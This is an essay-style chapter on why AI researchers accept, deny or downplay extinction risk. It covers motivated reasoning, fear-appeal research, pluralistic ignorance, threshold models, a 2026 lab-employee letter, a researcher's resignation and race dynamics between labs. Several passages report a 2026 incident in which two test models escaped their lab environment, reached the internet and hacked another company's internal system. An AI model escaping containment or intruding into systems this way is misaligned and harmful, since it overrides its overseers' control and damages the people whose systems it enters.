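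### Telling denial from disagreement

Denial means refusing to consider a claim seriously because of what it would mean if it were true. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration may be badly wrong, but after eight weeks of argument they had clearly considered the claim. Someone who rejects it after five minutes for a good reason isn't in denial either.

Motivated reasoning is harder to spot than a flat refusal, because people who want a conclusion still look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer. The psychologist Ziva Kunda demonstrated this in the 1980s by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men who drank a lot and men who drank little showed no such difference, so the women's doubts probably didn't come from knowing more about coffee.

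A similar study of AI would compare researchers who know the same things but have different amounts to lose. In a crude version of this comparison, using Field's survey, researchers in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But fewer than twenty people in the survey worked in industry, and academics' pride in their work on AI may give them as much to lose as industry employees' financial stake does. Comparing people who left frontier labs with people who stayed wouldn't help much either, since some left because they were worried.

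In a conversation, some kinds of behaviour are evidence of motivated reasoning:

- The person rejects an extrapolated trend as evidence of danger but accepts a similar one as evidence that AI will soon cure diseases.
- They call an objection decisive, lose it, and produce another without changing their estimate at all.
- They say what would change their mind, and when it happens they ask for something else.
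- Their opinion changes soon after they take a new job, and they can't point to anything they learned there.
- They say that they would rather not think about it.

Each of these except the last has innocent explanations. A sceptic may really have five independent objections, or may have learned things at a new job that they aren't allowed to repeat. One instance proves little, but several together are more convincing. The same behaviour counts against worried people too, for example if they treat every new AI failure as a warning and every success as a sign of dangerous capability.

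Bengio does rather well by these standards. He had not been worried, mainly because he thought human-level AI was far away, and when he stopped believing that, he changed his mind within months. This suggests that his earlier view was at least partly an honest disagreement about timing, and that he may be too hard on himself.

Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, discusses denial in a published dialogue with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Meindertsma reports that many people agree with the warnings but don't want to look into them because it feels so bad. Ivanov's mother said she wanted to believe he was wrong. These are fairly clear cases of denial, but they come from ordinary conversations, not from AI researchers defending a technical view.

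Meindertsma also notes that people dismiss the risk for different reasons. Some think powerful AI is far off, some expect it to be aligned by default, and some would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Meindertsma regards this last view as a way of coping. It could be, but it could also be a sincere judgment about what is valuable, and the way to answer it is to argue about values. The variety of objections isn't evidence of denial either. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris had different reasons for working on safety, and that doesn't suggest they were in denial.

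A lack of fear is also only weak evidence of denial. Meindertsma thought about AI safety for about seven years and believed in the risk without being frightened by it. Then he used GPT-4, imagined in detail how things might go wrong, and cried every few days for about two months. Krueger's polite but uninterested colleagues may also have believed in the risk without fearing it, or they may simply have disagreed with him.

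### Explaining opponents instead of answering them

Even if a worried researcher could prove that a sceptic dismisses the risk only to protect a salary, the sceptic's argument might still be right. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the mistake of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly.

Sceptics also question their opponents' motives and state of mind. Yann LeCun said in October 2026 that people in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push", that effective altruists at AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and that Anthropic's chief executive is "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also mentioned reports of mental health problems. The Financial Times had found that some staff at frontier labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because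 they feared their work could do serious harm. Their distress suggests that they sincerely believe in the danger, but people would be just as distressed by a danger they had overestimated.

LeCun also gave an argument, which is much more useful than the diagnoses. He said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done what they were asked, and had got out because their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". An outside security engineer could check that. Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI had just named the labs' poor grasp of security as a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun and the researcher seem to agree about the weakness but disagree about whether companies will fix it in time, and that disagreement is a better subject for a conversation than anyone's state of mind.

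Worried people also have motives for their beliefs. A person who has found friends, status and a mission in AI safety would lose a lot by concluding that the risk is small. Ivanov finds the work "a lot of fun", partly because of the fierce competition, and suspects that a less anxious person would feel less need to do it. Meindertsma doesn't enjoy it at all and sometimes has to avoid the subject to function. Both admit that their side has its own unhealthy ways of coping, and that sceptics could probably find many more.

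Personal motives can also make people who fear AI reluctant to oppose it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, asks why such people had so rarely considered trying to slow it down. Grace suggests that some hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, while others disliked being on the same side as Luddites or found the project of building a mind too interesting to oppose.

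Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Suppose employees would call their company's AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. If you think there is a 10% chance that it's dangerous, hearing an employee call it safe should lower your estimate only to 9%. Hearing an employee call it dangerous should raise it to 18%, because they had a reason to say the opposite. Likewise, a campaigner who says the danger is smaller than they had thought deserves particular attention. But their motives hardly matter once either offers an experiment that others can repeat.

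### Is the technology inevitable?

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but see no point in acting. Fatalism is the belief that nobody can change the outcome, or that one can't change it oneself. Some fatalists think the technology is inevitable, some think catastrophe is certain, and some think only that their own effort makes no difference. These beliefs need separate answers, since someone might think superintelligence is inevitable but expect it to go well.

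Grace argues against inevitability by listing valuable technologies that people have held back for caution or ethics. Few countries pursue human cloning or genetically modify babies, even without a treaty between them, and China imprisoned a researcher who edited babies' genes. Biologists paused some early work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on rules for it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

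Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

The list refutes the general claim that people always build whatever is useful and possible, but it doesn't show that they could stop AI. The demand for cloned babies is small, while AI is useful to almost every business and army, and anyone can copy an algorithm. The strep vaccine is also an example of caution that may have led to many deaths. Grace chose the cases because restraint had worked for a time, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

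Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it matters whether someone builds it in 2028 or 2048. Grace points out that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part would have to go into making AI safer. Public opinion and relations between countries can also change a lot in that time. But the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and computing power might accumulate in the meantime, making progress more sudden when it resumes.

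Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. They call a regulation worthless if it wouldn't stop every project, and they treat a pause that can't last forever as no pause at all. Grace admits this may be unfair, but it describes a real mistake, and asking "How much slower?" is a good way to correct it.

The fear that a rival would build the same system anyway is more specific, and whether it is justified depends on who the rivals are and what they would do. Believing that an outcome is nearly inevitable needn't make people passive. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said it was "very unlikely" that people would stop AI from becoming more capable, and gave this as his reason for working on AI without harmful intentions.

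### Is catastrophe certain?

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem in time, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers couldn't tell how much of this was an April Fool's joke. A MIRI colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and one of the answers in the post were jokes but the pessimism was sincere.

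Yudkowsky meant the post as a reason to continue, although it sounds like an invitation to give up. When an imaginary questioner in the post asked whether dignity meant accepting certain death without a fight, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous." He defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 90% risk is odds of 9 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, halving the odds of catastrophe counts as the same amount of progress whatever the starting odds. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely can therefore still measure whether their work is helping.

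He was also warning against plans that depend on several convenient assumptions, such as that alignment will be easy and that governments will act wisely, when it's very unlikely that all of them are true. He was warning, too, against unethical acts that seem justified because everyone will die otherwise.

The weakness of the logarithmic measure is that equal steps on it don't save equal numbers of people:

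| Risk now | Risk after halving the odds of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that the risk is 99.9%, and gives a 10% chance that it's only 50%. Work that halves the odds of catastrophe in the 99.9% case lowers the expected risk by 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09 percentage points. Work that halves them in the 50% case lowers it by 0.1 × 16.7, or about 1.7 points. If the two kinds of work are equally hard, the pessimist should mainly do the second. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, because the pessimist is deliberately making one optimistic assumption and keeping track of how unlikely it is.

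Certainty of doom is hard to defend. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives Yudkowsky's case that failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal, and that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time until others caught up. These are reasons for a high estimate, but to reach 99.9% one has to be almost sure that the argument contains no error and that no technical surprise or political agreement will prevent catastrophe. Even at MIRI, the five researchers who answered a survey the year before *AGI Ruin* appeared put the risk at between 66% and 98%. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* takes the danger seriously but rejects the step from "nobody has worked out how to align AI" to "we're doomed" if AI arrives soon.

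Other replies were about the framing's effect on readers. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's estimate for the sake of argument but found the framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind works out which cards those are and plays as if one will come. Ladish's advice is mathematically close to Yudkowsky's, since both writers want people to do whatever most improves a small chance of success, but they disagree about which image will help people do it.

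One reader said the post had brought them to tears, and another rejected anything that felt like giving up. A third realised that the experts had no plan and decided to work on alignment, so a gloomy message doesn't always make people passive.

MIRI (2024) announced that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority, a change that a fatalist would have had no reason to make.

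### Does one person's effort matter?

Reducing a risk can be worthwhile even when the risk is high, because cutting it from 90% to 89.9% lowers the chance of catastrophe by as much as cutting it from 10% to 9.9%. If eight billion lives are at stake, either reduction saves 8 million lives on average.

The probability of catastrophe can affect how much a given effort achieves. A project that halves the odds of catastrophe does more good at 90% than at 10%, as the table shows, but very little at 99.9%. Real projects needn't work like this. Some might remove a fixed share of the risk, or do nothing until enough people join. But someone who says "It's 90%, so why bother?" still has to explain why their effort would achieve less than it would at 10%.

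Bengio told TIME that he couldn't bring the risks to zero, but that if people could reduce the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of ten, they should do it. Few researchers have his influence, but one person's contribution can matter a lot even when it is too small to detect. If 10,000 people together reduce the risk by one percentage point, their average share is 0.0001 percentage points. With eight billion lives at stake, that share saves an expected 8,000 lives.

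The calculation uses invented numbers, and it can mislead because one more person may contribute much less than the average, while someone who speeds up a dangerous company makes a negative contribution. This form of fatalism is the most likely to be true of a particular person. But a researcher who says "I can't do anything useful" may be right about one action and wrong about another, so discussing specific actions is the way to test the claim.

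Meindertsma thinks that powerlessness also leads back to denial. A person who hears that AI may kill them looks for something to do, remembers that they aren't a politician, lobbyist or safety researcher, and finds the idea harder to accept. Meindertsma believes that offering them a way to help, such as campaigning for a pause, makes the danger easier to accept. Meindertsma campaigns for a pause and so has an interest in this view, but psychologists have spent decades testing a similar idea.

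### What research on fear suggests

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by telling them about a threat. Most research on fear appeals is about health, such as warnings about smoking. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which explains why the same warning can lead one person to act and another to avoid thinking about the threat.

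According to the model, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for instance by seeing a doctor. People who feel threatened but see no way to protect themselves try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

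If this is right, the message "AI will probably kill everyone, and nobody knows how to stop it" is very likely to produce denial, because it presents the greatest possible threat and no effective action.

The evidence supports part of the model. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with messages that contained little or no fear. This effect is modest. The typical person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

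In a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages had about twice the effect when they also told people they could do something effective (0.43 against 0.21). The meta-analysis found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired on average, so frightening people without offering a solution seems less effective rather than harmful. A stricter meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013 included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured actual behaviour. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could respond effectively.

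These results may not apply to AI researchers. Someone who reads a warning about smoking usually accepts that smoking causes cancer, and can take a step known to reduce their risk. A researcher may dispute the threat itself, and nobody can show them that changing their research topic would reduce it. Protection from AI also depends on what many other people do. Finally, the studies found stronger effects for one-off actions, such as a screening test, than for behaviour that people had to keep up, and a change of career takes years.

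The little evidence from AI is mixed. In Johanna's small study, the frightening article was more alarming than the hopeful one but less credible. Credibility matters more with an audience that can check the claims. The most useful lesson for persuading researchers is probably to offer a specific action along with the warning, such as an experiment they could run this year. The speaker has to be honest about the action's chances of working, as Marius Hobbhahn was about current approaches to safety.

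Bengio's story fits the model quite well. He was frightened, but he had a Turing Award, a research group and access to governments, so he had more ways to respond than almost anyone else in the field. A third-year doctoral student who reads the same arguments feels the same fear but doesn't have those options.

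## How does social pressure affect what researchers say and do?

A doctoral student who is frightened by the arguments may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues aren't worried. The strangers who responded calmly to David Krueger at conferences may each have been a little worried too, and mistaken one another's calm for a lack of concern. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. It also happens in lectures, when nobody asks a question because everyone thinks the rest of the room has understood.

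Telling people privately that their colleagues agree with them may not be enough to get them to speak up. Suppose a manager privately tells each of ten engineers that all ten would like their project to slow down. Each engineer now knows this but can't tell whether the others do, and might still expect blank looks on raising it. If the manager says it in a meeting, each engineer sees the others hear it too. It is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters when people are willing to act only if others will too.

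### Guessing what colleagues believe

To find pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both what they believe and what they think others believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced large language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Its results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, or about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then picked one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, to guess what share of their colleagues would agree.

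Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The share was 46% among women and 53% among those who identified as members of an underrepresented minority. Nearly a quarter of all respondents both thought such a catastrophe plausible and expected their field to do more good than harm.

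The 36% isn't a risk estimate, because "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or merely "not impossible." According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the people who ran the survey, respondents were also thinking of cases other than misaligned superintelligence, such as an AI system failing in unfamiliar conditions and setting off a weapons launch. But some of those who disagreed said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war.

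The guesses were often far from the truth:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
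| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Most researchers rejected the claim about scaling but thought that about half their colleagues accepted it. This looks like textbook pluralistic ignorance, but it could also come from guessing, since people who have no idea what their colleagues think will guess somewhere near 50%. Such guesses alone would overestimate support for unpopular views and underestimate support for popular ones, which is the pattern in most of the table. But guessing at random wouldn't produce the 36% for the statement about explainable models. Respondents who felt completely sure of their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident.

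Michael and colleagues report no such mismatch on the catastrophe question, and researchers' guesses on two related statements about AGI were close to the actual split of opinion. The survey shows that researchers can badly misjudge one another, but it isn't evidence that they were hiding a common fear of catastrophe in 2022.

### Ten people and their thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how groups with almost the same attitudes can behave very differently. Everyone in the model has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before they will. Suppose ten researchers at a company would all be willing to say publicly that AI might cause extinction, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks without encouragement. That is enough for the second to speak, two speakers are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have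 spoken.

Now change the second researcher's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person speaks, and everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows. The rule in both cases is

number speaking next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number speaking now

Starting from zero, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 in the first group, and 1, 1, 1 in the second. The average thresholds are almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.6. Someone who interviewed all twenty people in private would find almost no difference between the groups, yet in public the first group would appear to have ten worried researchers and the second only one.

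So silence is weak evidence that people aren't worried, and a sudden burst of public statements is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The members of the second group could also all speak out if they did so at once, since each would then have nine others speaking too. Someone organising a public statement can achieve this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together. Recruiting one more person who is willing to go first would also be enough. People also need fewer others to join them when the wording is milder or signatures are anonymous, though readers then learn less from each signature.

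The model counts everyone equally, though a chief scientist's signature encourages more people than an intern's. It also doesn't distinguish between reasons for waiting. The person with a threshold of 5 may have been worried all along and afraid to say so, or may have been unconvinced until five respected colleagues spoke, which would be deference. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

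### One sentence in 2023

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to make that easier, and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

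Under the threshold model, the statement was well designed. It was one sentence with no dates, mechanism or policy, so it gave people little to disagree with, and most researchers respected the first signatories listed. A student who brought up extinction the following week could point to two Turing Award winners who had signed. The less famous names had to be visible too, because a professor in a small subfield may care more about whether two or three colleagues have signed than about whether Hinton has.

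The signatures were weak evidence of how worried anyone was, since someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 90%. Signing also didn't commit anyone to act, and the three chief executives kept building more capable AI.

### A letter from inside the labs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which two of its test models escaped from a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The following week, on 28 July, staff at several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support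 an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from that evening lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, who cofounded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expects coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can all see that the others want to slow down too.

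The response surprised people who follow the labs closely. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it strong evidence of more support than he and others had thought. He also reports that it made Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project more optimistic. If those two had underestimated the support, many lab employees probably had as well. This is only indirect evidence of pluralistic ignorance, but it's better than anything in the 2022 survey.

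Mowshowitz thinks the wording was as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. The drafters wrote "pace" where others might have written "pause", asked for preparation instead of action, and didn't describe the threat in full. Nate Soares, who wants people to name the danger they actually fear, called this "softpedaling". He pointed out that if engineers were arguing about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close the bridge. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz prefers that sentence too, but thinks the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing.

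The comments on the letter show that its wording covered a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, said the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted". The letter made it common knowledge that many lab employees want the option to slow down, but it didn't show how many of them expect a catastrophe.

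About a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some may just value their privacy, and others may be thinking of future employers. Anthropic employees might even have felt pressure to sign, since their chief executive had.

Most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn, of 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. (The last figure is probably too high, because it includes signatures from other parts of Google.) If many of the rest had been waiting for a crowd, a list of 1,134 names should have prompted them to sign quickly, but by 2 August the total had risen only 17%, to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Some of the others may not have heard about the letter, but many probably had reasons unrelated to going first, such as disagreeing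 with it or thinking it wouldn't work. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back as chief executive, and that this one was aimed at a government that didn't want to share control of AI.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had signed the July letter, but his posts were much blunter. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." If he is right, the labs' own leaders were leading their staff and the public to underestimate how much concern there was.

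Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed the letter, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Neither endorsed everything Coxon had said. Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

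Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had been saying much the same as Coxon since 2023. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, while Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were ready to hear the worst about AI companies because most had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right.

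Critics replied that people talk about extinction to advertise how powerful the product is and to invite rules that would protect the biggest companies. That doesn't fit Coxon very well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, although he still has equity in OpenAI. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the July letter, says that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid that the warnings are meant seriously. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer their argument.

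Employees who speak up and stay also risk sounding sinister. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was less shocked by the resignation than by the replies from people who still worked there. Hubinger presumably thought he was being candid, but the title shows that an outsider can hear "we might kill everyone" as a threat.

### Old beliefs or new ones?

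The number of people who publicly say that AI might cause extinction depends on how many believe it and on how many of those are willing to say so:

share who say it = share who believe it × share of believers who say so

Suppose 30% of a lab's staff believe AI poses an existential risk, and 2% of those believers say so, which is 0.6% of the staff. Later, 6% of the staff say so. A change in belief can't explain this tenfold increase by itself, because if still only 2% of believers spoke, 300% of the staff would have to be believers. Believers must have become more willing to speak. But if only 8% of the staff had believed it at the start, and the same 0.6% had said so, either explanation could work. Belief might have risen to 80% of the staff, or 75% of the original believers might now be speaking. To tell which happened, we need to know what people thought before they spoke.

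There is good evidence that the belief is old. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey typically put the risk at 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI, which is close to Hubinger's figure. Stating the belief wasn't new at Anthropic either, since Joe Carlsmith had publicly given a double-digit probability of catastrophe when he joined in 2025.

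People now seem to expect the danger sooner. In his comment on the July letter, Matthew Rahtz of Google said the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had been writing his own code a year earlier and no longer wrote any. Bengio had similarly changed his mind about timing in 2023. Everyone then heard about the Hugging Face incident in the same week, which made it a good moment to speak for people who didn't want to be alone in doing so.

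The July letter therefore probably reflects both new beliefs about speed and a greater willingness to talk, while the September posts mostly expressed old beliefs to a new audience. An anonymous survey that asked lab employees the same questions every few months would be a much better way to separate changes in belief from changes in willingness to talk, but nobody appears to have published one.

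Public discussion changed quickly after the resignation. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg reports. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. By early December, Amodei had written a second essay on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

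Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, but development continued. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In *AI #197*, on 3 December, Mowshowitz described another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model.

### Why worried people keep building

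Coxon and Amodei seem to agree about much of the danger, so Amodei must have had some other reason to stay. Money is an obvious one. Anthropic's employees have to work there for six months before their equity vests, and Coxon left after four. In June the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee who plans to leave "after the next vesting date" can put it off again when that date has passed. Loyalty matters too. Calling your employer reckless also criticises your friends who work there, and it's easier to criticise the industry or the AI race than your own colleagues.

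Well-paid people can still have good arguments, and their most common one is about their rivals. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear that "less responsible" competitors would take over. The race argument is that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever we do, that if we stop, someone less careful will lead, and that a careful leader makes a catastrophe less likely, so we should carry on.

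The labs can defend each part of this. If one company stopped, the others would carry on at nearly the same speed. It would lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over laws and industry standards. American companies can't easily agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American labs could probably coordinate, but he sees a race with China as the bigger danger. Coxon himself told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to later. A company that sincerely believes the race argument should also want rules that bind everyone, and Amodei is now asking for them.

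Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this kind of problem, but the name may be wrong. Suppose there are two labs, and the staff of each think their own is the more careful. They care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and estimate its probability like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
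| We slow down | 5% | 25% |
| We race | 12% | 20% |

If the rival races, racing lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. If the rival slows down, though, slowing down is much better than racing. In a true prisoner's dilemma each side would race whatever the other did. This is what game theorists call an assurance game, where both sides will do the right thing if each is confident enough that the other will. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is the safer choice when

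5*p* + 25(1 − *p*) < 12*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 42%. A lab that raised its *p* from 30% to 50% should stop racing, without changing its mind about AI at all. Common knowledge can do this, and it's presumably what Schulman and Klingner had in mind.

The prize for coming first can turn the same situation into a real prisoner's dilemma. If a company values winning as much as a 10-point cut in risk, it will treat the 12% risk of racing against a slow rival as if it were 2%, and prefer that to the 5% risk it would get by slowing down. It will then race even if it completely trusts its rival, and only enforcement can help. The employees' comments mostly sound like an assurance game. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. But two companies preparing to sell shares at such valuations look more like players in a prisoner's dilemma.

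The race argument also depends on how much good a careful leader can do. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. If racing against a reckless rival only lowers the risk from 25% to 24%, slowing down becomes the better choice once the rival has more than a 12.5% chance of slowing down too. The table treats the rival's decision as fixed, although a lab that races gives its rival a reason to race. It also uses each lab's opinion of itself. Coxon said that at Anthropic it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and OpenAI's staff may well have similar fears about their rivals.

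Coxon also objects to private companies deciding on their own to develop such a technology, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Better numbers wouldn't answer this objection, because even the most careful lab in the world could still lack the right to take the risk for everyone else.

Someone trying to persuade a lab employee should therefore find out which of these beliefs matters to them. A person who already puts the risk at 15% and thinks the rival would be worse doesn't need another argument that AI is dangerous. It is more useful to ask what they would do if the rival stopped, and what evidence would convince them that it had.

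### Pressure to be worried

In some places, it is awkward to say that the risk is small. Marks remarked that senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned, which may be because they know more. But it also means that a new employee who puts the risk at 1% disagrees with the people who decide on promotions. A student on a safety fellowship faces similar pressure, because their mentors, friends and next job may all come from a community that takes a high estimate for granted.

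Some people in the field have said that it needs more disagreement. The *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* came out of a May 2023 workshop attended by researchers from several institutions. They recognised that their field still lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed, and committed themselves to changing that. The statement is about existential risk in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone was inflating estimates for AI.

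The risk estimates people state in a group can rise without anybody lying. Suppose five people at a fellowship dinner take turns giving their estimates. The first believes 40% and says so. The other four privately think 5%, but each allows for the chance that the others know better and gives a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of those they have heard. They say 22.5%, 18%, 16% and 15%. A newcomer hears an average of 22%, when the average private estimate is 12% and four of the five people believe 5%. If one of those four had spoken first, the newcomer would have heard much lower numbers from the same group.

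The threshold model applies here too. A fellow who has come to doubt the argument may be waiting for one other person to say so first, and a room full of such fellows would look unanimous. Researchers can also face pressure from both sides at once. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July letter expecting it to upset "accelerationist followers", who want AI to advance quickly, and made them a promise to fight against a permanent pause.

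A group can avoid much of this by having everyone write down an estimate anonymously before anyone speaks. In a conversation between two colleagues, the worried one can ask what the other thinks before giving their own estimate, and can describe the field's opinions accurately. A researcher who believes that nobody serious worries about extinction should hear about the 5% median and the 2023 statement. One who has only met worried people should hear that most lab employees didn't sign the letter, and that some who did don't think the current pace is dangerous.
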